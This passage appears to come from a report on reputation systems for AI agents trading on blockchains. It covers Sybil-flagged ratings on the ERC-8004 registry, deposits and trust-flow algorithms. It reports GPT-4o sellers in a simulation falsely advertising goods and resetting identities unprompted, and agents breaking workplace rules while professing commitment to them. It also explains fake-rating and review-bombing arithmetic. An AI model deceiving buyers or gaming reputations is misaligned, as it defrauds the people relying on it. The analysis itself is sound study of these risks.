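Hardly any ratings include evidence that the reviewer used the service. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and practically all on BSC had neither proof of payment nor a reference to a particular task.

Some reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so the researchers also looked for payments on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made a USDC transfer of the kind x402 uses, to anyone, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The others had not paid for anything through x402 in USDC from the address they reviewed from. They could still have used a free service, paid by card, or paid from a different wallet, so the missing payments don't prove that their ratings are false, but a buyer can't tell which reviewers were customers.

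Faking a rating costs very little compared with the money agents receive. Xiong and colleagues identified x402 payments to individual agents on Base and found that the median agent with any such income had received $0.70, which is 259 times the $0.0027 cost of a rating. This comparison is only a rough guide to the profit from cheating, because past income isn't the same as the extra income a better score would bring. But if a fake rating brings a seller of worthless forecasts even one more customer who pays one cent, the seller receives more than three times what the rating cost.

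The potential gain also has no fixed limit. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' payments, points out that a reputation score doesn't restrict how much a buyer may spend when relying on it. A rating that cost a quarter of a cent could help win a $500 order as easily as a one-cent order.

### Reviewers with a common funder

A seller can get around the registry's ban on rating one's own agent just by sending a little money to a new address and posting the rating from there.

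Reviewers need the blockchain's own currency to pay network fees, and the first transfer of it to each reviewer stays on the public record. Xiong and colleagues looked up who sent these transfers and grouped reviewers whose first money led back to the same address, including reviewers on different blockchains. They flagged the members of these groups as Sybil identities, then removed their ratings to see what was left.

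| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of rated agents left with no rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On the BSC blockchain, about 45 flagged addresses wrote nearly all of the 29,444 ratings.

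Some of the groups behave much like one party with many accounts. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and about 80 of those ratings gave a score of 100. The published measure of repetition implies that each of the nine rated all three agents. A seller promoting a few of its own agents would produce this pattern.

On the Base blockchain, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. Most of the wallets made exactly eight transactions before they rated any agents. Each wallet then gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 wallets were never active again.

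The largest group on BSC is harder to interpret. Its 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. They wrote 6,295 of these in a single day. No person writes reviews at that rate, but nearly three quarters of the group's ratings were scores of 70, a strange choice for anyone trying to promote an agent.

### How far to trust the flags

The flags depend entirely on the assumption that reviewers with a common funder are coordinated. But as with payments, honest platforms also fund many wallets from one address. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders but do not mention exchanges, which typically send withdrawals from ordinary accounts. Two strangers who withdrew their first ether from the same exchange wallet would therefore count as a coordinated group. In their study of payments, Ling and colleagues avoided this mistake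 by not using exchanges to link wallets.

Nobody knows how many of the flags are wrong for this reason. Xiong and colleagues don't report applying the same rule to a random sample of ordinary blockchain users, which would be one way to find out. If half of those users also shared a first funder with someone else in the sample, the 73.5% figure for Ethereum would be much less striking.

The rule can also miss real coordination because it excludes smart contracts as funders. On its own, it would not flag the 80 contract-funded wallets on Base, which are among the clearest cases in the study. The researchers found them by tracing the contract's transactions back to an operator.

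*AgentValve* describes the flagged reviewers as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns". Xiong and colleagues also use this term when they explain their method, and it is more accurate than their summary, which states that these reviewers exhibit coordinated Sybil behaviour.

Even when a flag correctly identifies connected reviewers, they may have no connection to the seller. Suppose a company assesses the risk of every agent on Base and publishes its results from twenty wallets. A buyer should count the twenty ratings of an agent as one opinion, but has no reason to discard that opinion. Common tags on Base such as "contractrisk" and "counterparty" suggest that some reviewers do assess risk. Xiong and colleagues remove every flagged rating instead of keeping one per group, so they probably overstate how many agents have no usable rating.

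On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and 92.6% of these were from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such a claim doesn't indicate whether a rating is genuine, because the registry doesn't check it.

Their own data complicate this conclusion. In 669 of the 770 ratings, the claim included the unique number of an x402 payment, and every number matched a real transfer. All but one of the transfers went to the escrow account of a single platform, the Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds a buyer's money until the work is finished. Only 57 ratings were not flagged, so at least 612 flagged ratings cite a real payment.

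Sellers might have bought from themselves through the platform, or reviewers might have copied the numbers of other people's payments from the public record. These reviewers might also have been real customers whose wallets had the same funder for an innocent reason. In that case, the flags would be wrong for the ratings with the best evidence behind them.

### When suspicious ratings lower a score

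If sellers wrote most of the flagged ratings to praise themselves, removing those ratings should lower scores. Xiong and colleagues could test this only for agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings.

| Effect of flagged ratings on the score | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with both kinds | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
| Median effect, in points | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |
| Mean effect, in points | +10.9 | −11.5 | −5.2 |

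On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised scores most for agents with a valid file and a declared service, by a median of 15.9 points. This fits self-promotion, since the owners of these agents have something to sell. On BSC and Base, however, the flagged ratings lowered scores on average.

Some reviewers may have been attacking competitors, which is as easy as self-promotion. If the lowest possible rating is zero, an attacker who wants to lower the mean of *n* existing ratings from *m* to *t* needs to add *n*(*m* − *t*) / *t* ratings of zero, rounded up. For the seller with four ratings averaging 85, three zeros would bring the mean below 50.

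Automated reviewers could have the same effect without any hostile intent. A program that gives everyone 70 lowers the average of an agent whose other reviewers gave it 90. Mixed scales could also lower averages, because a "yes" recorded as 1 counts as a very low score when averaged with ratings out of 100. The data don't show which explanation matters most.

This uncertainty affects how a scoring service should treat suspicious ratings. One service used to penalise agents that had them. Its developers said in the forum discussion of *ERC-8210*, a proposed standard for agent assurance, that they were considering ignoring the ratings instead, because fake ratings cost almost nothing to produce and anyone can post them about somebody else's agent. Under a penalty, a seller could damage a rival by praising it from a group of obviously connected wallets. The service also checks whether the reviewers'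 funder is the agent's owner, which helps to distinguish self-promotion from an outsider's ratings.

Xiong and colleagues did not measure what manipulated scores cost buyers, and they could not observe activity off the blockchain. A participant in the discussion of OB-David's study similarly suggested that agents may evaluate one another privately and record only a few of the results.

Ratings may have become more concentrated since then. TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* counts more ratings, 374,082 on Base. Three quarters of them were for a single agent and came from 62 addresses. TrustAgent is a vendor with an interest in the subject, so its figures need more caution than an academic study's, but they suggest that readers can learn very little about the market as a whole from the total number of ratings.

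### What the designers intended

ERC-8004's designers expected buyers to combine ratings and consider the reviewers' own reputations, rather than rely on a plain average. The standard's first draft, from August 2025, already assumed that most scoring would happen outside the blockchain. In the Ethereum forum discussion that followed, the designers explained that nobody would decide whether to trust an agent from a single rating, and that combining ratings and accounting for reviewers' reputations is difficult to do on a blockchain.

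The standard's designers also considered accepting ratings only with proof of payment, but decided against it because some services are free, some customers pay outside the blockchain, and one payment may cover several jobs. They didn't want to tie the standard to a particular payment system either. When another participant proposed deposits, someone replied on Ethereum's forum that a simple deposit would offer little security without a way to settle disputes, and that a single built-in scheme would not suit every use.

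One change between drafts made manipulation easier. A later draft from Ethereum required every score to be between 0 and 100, which would have prevented one extreme rating from setting the average. The live version dropped this limit, which lets reviewers record revenue, response times and losses.

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper after hearing back. The researchers accept that the registry was designed to leave scoring to others. But they object that the systems meant to judge reviewers do not yet exist, and that outside scoring services still have to start from ratings that are easy to fake.

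Several outside services now score agents, and buyers need to examine how. According to Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)*, the company's ERC-8004 explorer gives each agent a score from 0 to 100. On networks without the validation registry, ratings determine about 59% of the score, resistance to Sybil attacks 24% and reliability 18%. If each part also runs from 0 to 100, an agent with perfect ratings and reliability but a Sybil-resistance score of 0 would still get about 76, unless the formula discounts suspicious reviewers when it calculates the ratings. A service could avoid this by multiplying the parts instead of adding them, so that a very low Sybil-resistance score would cancel the benefit of good ratings.

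HOL's *Feedback Scorecard* gives a good average a higher score when more ratings support it. This makes sense when reviewers are independent, since a thousand satisfied customers are better evidence than three. But a seller on Base can add a thousand ratings for about $2.70, so the rule may reward the sellers who fake the most.

In a 2026 post on Ethereum's forum, the maker of CardZero, a wallet for AI agents, addressed the problem of mixed rating scales. The post describes a separate pair of registries that do not compute an average. Each rating carries a digital fingerprint of a public document that sets out the scoring rules, so a buyer can limit comparisons to ratings that cite the same rules. A dishonest reviewer can still cite the rules without following them.

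### Six proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next revision of the standard, but have not built or tested any of them. The right-hand column gives an obvious way around each one.

| Recommendation | What could still get past it |
|---|---|
| Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail | A trivial service that answers requests |
| Give each tag a unit, a range and a direction, and create one standard tag for overall ratings | False ratings on the correct scale |
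| Calculate a median or similar summary, cap extreme values, and limit each reviewer's weight | Ratings from many new addresses |
| Link each rating to a payment or task, or at least count ratings with and without evidence separately | Payments to oneself |
| Make a rating cost more as its influence grows, for example through deposits or payment volume | An attack that earns more than it costs |
| Group reviewers by funder or confirmed identity, limit each group's weight, and extend the ban on rating oneself to wallets linked to the owner's funding | Wallets funded separately through exchanges |

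The measures would work better together than separately. A cap and a median make an attacker use many ratings, a limit per reviewer makes the attacker use many addresses, and a limit per funder makes the attacker hide where those addresses got their money. Each of these measures adds some work, but only requiring costs to rise with influence ties the cost of an attack to what the attacker can gain.

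Some of these rules could also block honest reviewers. Xiong and colleagues want the registry to check a proof of payment by confirming that money reached the rated agent's registered wallet before the rating. But customers of the Agent Commerce Protocol pay into escrow, and the platform then pays the seller at another address. In the data, none of those addresses matched a registered wallet. The check would therefore reject the 668 ratings that cite real payments into escrow, unless the registry also tracked the platform's payouts.

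If the registry grouped reviewers by funder and treated exchanges as ordinary funders, thousands of unrelated customers of one exchange might have to share the influence of a single reviewer. If it ignored exchanges instead, a seller could fund its fake reviewers through one. An identity check could distinguish unrelated customers from a seller's fake reviewers, but reviewers would have to give up some privacy.

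No revision has yet changed how the reputation registry works. In June 2026, discussion on Ethereum's forum was mainly about the validation registry and extensions that others could build around the standard. In October, Xiong and colleagues were still making recommendations for a future revision. One extension, *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), is already final. It defines a common way for outside providers to examine a registered agent's code, website and wallet.

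## What do sellers do when only ratings restrain them, and do deposits help?

Ratings can mislead even when real customers wrote all of them honestly. A rating describes a past sale, so a buyer who relies on it assumes the seller still has the same reasons to behave well. Those reasons can disappear without any change in the ratings.

### When honesty pays

In the forecast market, a seller earns $0.40 from an honest $1.00 sale and an extra $0.60 by sending a worthless forecast instead. If the cheated customer leaves a bad rating and nobody buys from the seller again, cheating is worthwhile only if the profit from the lost sales is worth less than that extra $0.60.

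A future sale is worth less to the seller than a sale today, partly because it may never happen. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value of the next sale's profit relative to this one's. If each honest sale earns π, all later sales together are worth

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ / (1 − δ)

Honesty pays if the gain from cheating once, *g*, is smaller than this:

g < δπ / (1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, the forecast seller's future sales are worth 0.9 × $0.40 / 0.1 = $3.60, six times what it would gain by cheating. Honest ratings are therefore enough to stop it from cheating, but several common situations change this result.

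A seller about to leave the market has no future sales to lose. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2010 which found that eBay sellers received 44% more negative feedback before they left the site. Some may have left because business was already going badly, so the figure doesn't show how many planned to cheat before leaving.

A seller can also build a record on small sales and then cheat on a large one. If a customer pays in advance for ten forecasts, the seller saves $6.00 by sending ten worthless ones, which is more than the $3.60 its future business is worth. Its earlier ratings are all accurate, but they come from sales where it had little to gain by cheating.

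Slow ratings have a similar effect, because the seller can cheat several customers before the first complaint appears. With δ = 0.9, cheating is profitable if the seller can complete five sales before then. The seller gains $2.46 in today's terms and gives up later sales worth $2.36. A service that sells data to software can make five sales in seconds, while a human shopkeeper might need an afternoon.

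### Starting again under a new name

Now suppose the seller can come back by opening a new identity, at a cost *c*, and immediately have the same standing as before. Cheating then costs it at most *c*, however valuable its old reputation was. If *c* is one cent, the seller loses at most one cent instead of $3.60 in future sales, so a gain of $0.60 is reason enough to cheat.

Buyers can make a new start more expensive by treating newcomers worse than established sellers. In the forecast market, they could demand a discount on every newcomer's first sale. A seller that cheats and restarts gives this discount on its next sale, so with δ = 0.9 the discount has to exceed $0.60 / 0.9, or about 67 cents, to deter cheating. A newcomer would then have to sell its first forecast for less than 33 cents, although it costs 60 cents to produce. Honest newcomers would take the same loss, since buyers can't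 tell them from returning cheats.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved that a market with free identities can't avoid this kind of loss. In their model, many players meet in random pairs. Each gains 1 if both cooperate. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the history of every name, but players can change names for free and occasionally cheat by accident.

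The model has a stable outcome in which newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players often cheat them. Friedman and Resnick showed that no other stable outcome produces substantially more cooperation. Players could in theory trust all newcomers and punish everyone whenever anyone cheats, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake almost every round, so cooperation would collapse.

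The overall loss is small. If players stay for ten rounds on average, they get about 95% of what full cooperation would give them, so each loses about half of one round's gain. The model may understate the loss in markets where a newcomer needs many sales to build a record. It also assumes the history is accurate. A seller that can buy its own first forecast and rate it highly avoids the loss newcomers would otherwise bear.

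### A good name with someone else behind it

According to research that Friedman and Resnick cite, sellers who can privately sell a name along with its ratings cheat less before they leave the market, because they want to keep its record clean for the sale. But customers who relied on the name then deal with a new owner they know nothing about, who might be less skilled or might want the name for one large fraud.

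The public list of an ERC-8004 token's past owners doesn't show a private sale in which the owner hands over the secret key that controls the account. Such a sale is risky for the buyer because the seller still knows the key, but a buyer that plans to use the name for only a day may accept that risk.

An AI agent's behavior can also change without a new owner, when its operator replaces the model or rewrites the instructions. This can happen between one sale and the next, whereas a human firm usually has to change staff or habits before its standards fall.

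An average rating falls slowly when a seller's quality drops. Suppose a service has 1,000 honest ratings that average 90 out of 100, and its operator switches to a cheaper model whose work deserves 50. After 100 more honest ratings, the average is still (90,000 + 5,000) / 1,100 = 86.4. Giving recent ratings more weight would help, but would also make the score easier to move with a few fake ratings.

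Operators may unintentionally change how an agent behaves when they replace its model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models with the same role description, rules and record of past decisions. In 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields, the agents were put under pressure to break workplace rules. Agents running on Gemma4-31B broke the rules in 2.9% of cases, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 6.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Replacing Gemma with GLM would have more than doubled violations, while swapping GLM and DeepSeek made no clear difference. Running the same model again changed its result by less than one percentage point.

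Before each test, Kang and colleagues asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. All three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules every time, so a buyer that questioned the agent would not have noticed the swap. But the differences are small, and the test used multiple-choice decisions about rules, which may not predict the quality of paid work.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that bad actors could use large groups of cloned or model-swapped agents to avoid the consequences of a bad reputation. A buyer might protect itself by asking for ratings of a specific version of an agent, but it would still need a way to check which version is running.

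### Why a good reputation can make cheating more tempting

*Tempting the Agent* shows why it can be a mistake to trust a seller more because it has more to lose, if the seller can abandon its identity. A better reputation brings in more future business, but it also leads customers to entrust the seller with more money now.

The study is a mathematical model of a single seller. The seller's reputation has two parts, an average score and a measure of how much recent evidence supports that score. Together they determine how much money customers entrust to the seller in each period. Customers entrust nothing to a seller with a high score but no record behind it, or to one with a long record of bad scores. Each period, the seller either works honestly for a fee or takes a share of the entrusted money and continues under its damaged identity or a new one. An honest seller also chooses how much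 to spend on quality, which affects its later ratings.

In the study's main example, an honest seller keeps 6% of the entrusted money as its fee, and a cheat can take 70%. Suppose customers entrust a seller with $100 per period and δ is 0.9. If its reputation changes only slowly, the seller can expect about the same fee in every period, so honest work is worth

$6 + 0.9 × $6 + 0.9² × $6 + … = $6 / 0.1 = $60

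Cheating brings in $70 immediately, which is $10 more. If starting again costs $5, cheating pays. A less reputable seller that handles only $20 would gain just $2 by cheating, which doesn't cover the $5, so it stays honest. (These sums leave out the small income that a cheat earns after restarting.)

More generally, if a cheat can take a share θ of the money and the honest fee is a share *f*, a better reputation increases the temptation when

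θ(1 − δ) > f

In the example, 0.7 × 0.1 is 0.07, slightly more than the fee of 0.06. If δ is 0.95 instead, the left side falls to 0.035, honest work is worth $120 for every $100 entrusted, and a better reputation makes the seller safer. A buyer therefore can't conclude much from a high score without also knowing how patient the seller is and how much the seller could steal. The formula applies when each new rating changes the reputation only a little. The study found that with faster changes, temptation could rise at some levels of reputation and fall at others.

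The model also includes two possible outcomes for a seller that cheats: it keeps its name with a lower score, or it has to start again under a new name. Cheating is generally less attractive when the seller has to start again, because it loses all of a valuable record instead of part of it. The seller can't choose between these outcomes in the model, but on an open registry it can choose whichever leaves it better off.

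These results show what could happen but don't measure how often it does. The numbers are illustrative, and customers in the model respond to reputation by a fixed rule, so they never become suspicious of a seller that suddenly has a lot to gain. The model also assumes that all ratings are genuine and that customers always find out about cheating.

A deposit can make cheating unprofitable. Suppose the seller with $100 in its care must put down $10, which it loses if it cheats. Cheating now brings in $60 instead of $70. The deposit also makes honest work less valuable, because the seller could have invested the money. If the lost return is 3% per period, the value of honest work falls from $60 to $57. Cheating still brings in $3 more than honest work, but that no longer covers the $5 cost of starting again.

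### GPT-4o sellers with only ratings to restrain them

In a study published in May 2026, Lei and colleagues tested both ratings and deposits in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten AI sellers traded with ten AI buyers for ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version five times. All the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Sellers offered products of high or low quality at fixed prices and could advertise either kind as high quality. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

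| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the seller | $4 | $2 |
| Price, if advertised as such | $8 | $3 |
| Value to the buyer | $12 | $4 |

The seller and the buyer each gained $4 from an honest sale of a high-quality product. Selling a low-quality product as high quality earned the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4.

In the version with only ratings, buyers gave each purchase a thumbs up or down, and sellers could wipe their record and start again after the market had run for a while. In every round, the researchers also asked sellers questions that described an opportunity and offered two answers, one that exploited it and one that didn't.

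| Situation in the question | Answers that exploited it |
|---|---|
| This is the last round | 100% |
| Your reputation is ruined, but you can start afresh | 63.4% |
| The market has just opened and buyers know nothing about you | 43.4% |
| You could cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Ratings appear late | 16.2% |

These answers are doubtful evidence for Lei and colleagues' view that the agents discovered the weaknesses of ratings for themselves, because each question pointed out the weakness and suggested a way to exploit it. In the question about the last round, the researchers asked whether the seller would switch to low quality "to maximize profit", which its instructions had already named as its only goal. In the question about a ruined reputation, they told every seller that it had committed fraud, whether or not it had.

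The 23.2% figure needs particular care, because Lei and colleagues use it to measure intent to build a reputation on cheap sales and exploit it on expensive ones. The question was only about cutting prices, "potentially" to use the reputation later, and an honest new business might do the same.

The sellers' actions are better evidence. In an average run, 45.8 of the 357 products sold (about 13%) were low-quality goods advertised as high quality, and sellers reset their identities 10.6 times. Elsewhere, Lei and colleagues report 131.6 falsely advertised products per run, or 26.2% of listings, also for a market with only ratings. It is unclear why the figures differ, but in both cases the sellers cheated without being told to.

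The sellers could have cheated much more. Each had $18 per round to spend on production, enough for nine low-quality products. Selling all nine as high quality would have earned $54, compared with $16 from honestly selling four high-quality products. Bad ratings would not have reduced these earnings, because the buyers had so much money that they bought everything offered. The sellers didn't know this, since their instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

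The experiment therefore shows how GPT-4o behaves when it believes ratings matter, but not how well ratings work when buyers avoid badly rated sellers. Newer models might cheat more or less than GPT-4o.

### What happened when sellers could put down deposits

In the other version of the market, sellers could also back a claim with an optional deposit, which Lei and colleagues call a warrant. The deposit for a claim of high quality was $8. A buyer who had received a low-quality product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would then receive the seller's $8.

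| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality products sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low-quality products sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234.0 | $1,625.4 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776.0 | $1,485.4 |

With deposits, deception fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, and buyers' total gain almost doubled. Sellers also earned more, because they produced many more high-quality goods. In their written reasoning, sellers restrained only by ratings focused mostly on repairing their reputations, and thoughts of deception became more common in the last three rounds. Sellers wrote more about product quality and honest advertising when they had deposits, and their thoughts of deception did not increase near the end. A deposit can discourage cheating in the last round because a seller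 that cheats loses the money at once, even if it has no future sales.

However, the totals suggest that no seller ever lost a deposit. Multiplying the average sales by the profit on each kind gives

364.6 × $4 + 83.0 × $1 + 14.0 × $6 = $1,625.4

This is exactly the reported profit, without subtracting any lost deposits. The buyers' total also matches without any income from challenges. Dishonest sellers may have made their false claims without a deposit, or buyers may not have challenged them. The reported totals may also leave out the penalties. If the totals are complete, the mere option of a deposit, or the instructions explaining it, made sellers more honest.

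Because buyers bought everything, including products without a deposit, a seller that cared only about profit would still have made false claims and put down no deposit. Lei and colleagues predict that if buyers refuse products that are claimed to be high quality but have no deposit, honest sellers will have to provide one and will get it back, while dishonest sellers will lose either the sale or the deposit. A voluntary deposit can therefore separate honest sellers from dishonest ones, but only if buyers insist on it.

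The researchers also tried to put economic pressure on sellers by posting messages about rising platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. The table shows how many products sellers then falsely advertised per run.

| Message | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Urgent debt | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Deposits made little difference when sellers were told of a price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that deposits are weakest when competition reduces the profit from honest work, but prices in this market were fixed, so the message can only have affected how sellers thought. Surprisingly, all three groups with only ratings cheated far less than sellers who received no such message. Sellers in the pressured markets could also talk to one another, which may explain why they cheated less. There were only five runs of each kind,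 and results varied widely between runs, so they are weak evidence of how well deposits would work in a real crisis.

### How large a deposit needs to be

In TruthMarketTwin, a seller who backs a false claim with a deposit earns $6, minus $8 if a challenge succeeds. If the chance of a successful challenge is *p*, the seller can expect to earn 6 − 8*p* dollars, compared with $4 for honest high-quality work. Honesty pays better only if *p* is above one quarter.

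For any deposit *D*, the rule is

p × D > production cost saved by cheating

In the simulated market, cheating saved $2 ($4 − $2), so an $8 deposit was enough if buyers successfully challenged more than one in four false claims. In the forecast market, cheating saves $0.60. If one in ten cheated customers challenges successfully, the deposit on a $1 forecast must exceed $6, and if only one in a hundred does, it must exceed $60.

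This penalty doesn't depend on the seller's future business or on the cost of a new identity, so deposits are attractive in a market with free accounts. A seller that cheats and then abandons its account still loses the deposit. But the deposit has to grow with the number of sales it covers. If a seller deposits $6 once and then sells 1,000 worthless forecasts before anyone complains, it saves $600 in production costs and loses $6.

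### Human buyers and AI sellers

In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) had 250 people trade with AI sellers over about 5,000 rounds. They report that the sellers used deception and that deposits on claims limited it with human buyers too.

The working paper *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) uses regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly each signal affected sales, apparently in the same experiment. The estimated effect was 0.3088 for a deposit and 0.1623 for reputation, and the paper concludes that deposits were nearly twice as effective. That comparison depends on how the researchers measured reputation, because a large difference in ratings should affect sales more than a small one.

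Products with deposits also made their first sale sooner, by nearly half the length of the experiment. This matters most for new sellers, because a deposit can give buyers a reason to trust a seller that would otherwise have to accept losses until it had a record. According to the working paper, deposits penalised cheats without reducing the sales or profits of honest sellers.

The paper criticises ratings for putting the burden on cheated customers, who must first lose money and then take the time to complain. Deposits have the same weakness, since a cheated customer still has to act, but they let the customer recover the loss.

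### Checking, complaining and locking up money

Deposits work only if someone can easily establish whether a claim was true. This was easy in TruthMarketTwin because its software had a record of every product's quality. A real buyer can compare a forecast with the next day's weather, but even a good forecast is sometimes wrong, so one wrong forecast doesn't prove that the seller misrepresented its quality. Friedman and Resnick point out that a deposit requires an authority to decide when a seller has misbehaved, and that internet users often distrust such authorities.

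Mistakes by that authority weaken the deposit. Suppose an honest seller loses its deposit with probability *e*. Honest work in the simulated market then earns 4 − 8e dollars instead of $4, and honesty pays better only when

p − e > 1/4

If the authority wrongly punishes one honest sale in ten, buyers must successfully challenge more than 35% of false claims, rather than 25%. Mistakes are more likely when the buyer receives the deposit, because a satisfied customer can then profit from a false complaint.

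Buyers must also find it worthwhile to complain. In TruthMarketTwin, a successful challenge brought the buyer $7 after the fee, nearly as much as the product's price. But many x402 purchases cost about a cent. If checking the work and filing a complaint costs ten cents, an agent designed only to save its owner money won't complain unless the deposit pays more than that, so the deposit would need to be at least ten times the price. Software might complain more reliably than people, but its owner still has to pay for the checks.

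Deposits of this size can be hard on small sellers. A company that sells 1,000 forecasts a day makes a daily profit of $400. With a deposit of $6 per forecast, it needs $6,000 if buyers have one day to complain and $180,000 if they have 30. At an interest rate of 10% a year, locking up this money costs about $1.64 a day in the first case and $49 in the second. The interest is affordable either way, but a small company may not have $180,000 or be able to borrow it.

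Friedman and Resnick describe a similar problem with entry fees. A fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest people with less money. Unlike a fee, a deposit is returned to an honest seller, but the seller still has to find the money first.

Larger deposits may also make honest sellers less careful. In the model of *Tempting the Agent*, the required deposit grows with the seller's business, so the cost of locking up money reduces the profit from each additional customer. The seller then has less reason to spend money on good work that would attract more customers. The study therefore recommends the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. To reduce the cost to honest sellers, it also suggests using assets that have few other uses or that earn interest while locked up. But an asset with few other uses may be hard to value, and if its price collapses, the seller loses little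 by forfeiting it.

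## Can a rating be made expensive to fake?

Deposits work only if sellers and buyers agree in advance to use them. Without an agreement, a buyer can still look at who a seller's customers are. Suppose the agent that plans deliveries has never bought a forecast but has bought good maps from one company for months. If the map company's other customers regularly buy forecasts from a particular seller, that is better evidence than praise from unknown addresses. The seller can open as many addresses as it likes, but it would have to pay for maps with each one to make it a customer of the map company.

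To make ratings harder to fake, several systems use records of past dealings to extend trust from parties the buyer already knows to strangers.

### Why trust needs a starting point

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) applied the idea to file-sharing networks, where malicious computers answered requests with fake files. In EigenTrust, each computer counts its good downloads from each other computer and subtracts the bad ones. It sets negative results to zero and divides the rest by their total, so the trust it gives out adds up to 1.

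An imaginary walker then moves from computer to computer, choosing each next stop with probability proportional to how much the current computer trusts it. A computer's score is the share of time the walker spends there, so trust from a highly rated computer counts for more.

Malicious computers could trap the walker by trusting only one another. EigenTrust therefore gives the walker a fixed probability *a* at each step of jumping back to one of a few computers that the designers trust. If *a* is 0.1, the walker escapes from a closed group after ten steps on average. In simulations where up to 70% of computers were malicious but didn't coordinate, EigenTrust kept fake files to about 10% of downloads. Kamvar and colleagues call the trusted computers essential and warn that none of them must belong to a malicious group.

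Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that some starting point of this kind is unavoidable, and *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) builds on their result. The proof concerns symmetric rules, which use only the pattern of links between accounts and ignore who the accounts are. An average of everyone's ratings is symmetric, and so is a count of a seller's customers. No symmetric rule can resist Sybil identities unless it gives everybody the same score. An attacker could build a complete copy of the network out of fake accounts, with a counterpart for every real participant. Because the copy has the same pattern of links as the original, the best seller's counterpart would get the same score as the best seller.

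This result doesn't apply to a rule that starts from a particular buyer, because the attacker can't copy that buyer's position. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, therefore treats full personalisation, in which each reader gets its own set of scores, as necessary for resisting Sybil identities. It isn't sufficient, however, because Stannat and colleagues describe an attack on a personalised version of PageRank, the method for ranking web pages that inspired EigenTrust's walker. The attacker opens one fake account and links it very heavily to the main account in both directions, so the walker keeps going back and forth between them.

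### Trust that runs out

Maximum flow resists this attack. If each link between two accounts is pictured as a pipe as wide as the trust between them, the maximum flow from a buyer to a seller is the most water that could run from one to the other through all the pipes at once. If every route to a group of fake accounts passes through a single pipe of width 5, no more than 5 units of water can reach them, however many wide pipes connect the fake accounts to each other.

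Stannat and colleagues point out that this still leaves a gap. No fake account can score more than 5, but a hundred of them can score 5 each, so a buyer who trusts each one for up to $5 could lose $500.

In *Bazaar* (2011), Post, Shah and Mislove closed this gap by making each purchase use up trust. (Their system is unrelated to Coinbase's catalogue of the same name.) They designed it for sites such as eBay, where one fraudster had used 260 accounts and fake praise to steal over $717,000. Bazaar links users who have traded with each other, and the capacity of each link is the total value of their successful trades. Before a purchase, the site's operator computes the maximum flow from the buyer to the seller through these links and flags the sale if the flow is less than the price.

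If the sale goes ahead, the system puts credit equal to the price on hold along the routes it used. What happens next depends on the buyer:

| Buyer's feedback | Credit on hold | Link between buyer and seller |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Returns to the routes | Grows by the price |
| Neutral, or none before a deadline | Returns to the routes | Unchanged |
| Negative | Disappears for good | Unchanged, unless it was part of a route |

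Suppose a fraudster has honestly sold $5 worth of goods and recorded another $500 in sales between its own accounts. Those accounts can steal only $5 in total, because every theft uses up the same $5 of credit. In general, a group of cheats can't steal more than the value of what it has honestly sold, as long as its victims complain.

Post and colleagues tested the system on 90 days of British eBay sales in five categories. It wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of the sales that had gone well. But they simulated only users with at least five trades, so the figures don't show how it would treat newcomers.

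Buyers also have a reason not to complain, because a complaint destroys credit on their own links as well as the seller's. Post and colleagues argue that this will keep buyers from complaining falsely, but a truthful complaint destroys just as much credit. A cheated buyer that stays silent gets its credit back, so an agent that cares only about its own future purchases might not complain.

### From payments to a personal ranking

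Anduin, which Ramji and colleagues at Circle proposed in November 2026, uses only the payments already on the blockchain and needs no complaints, ratings or operator. The researchers collected 66.1 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million, made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026.

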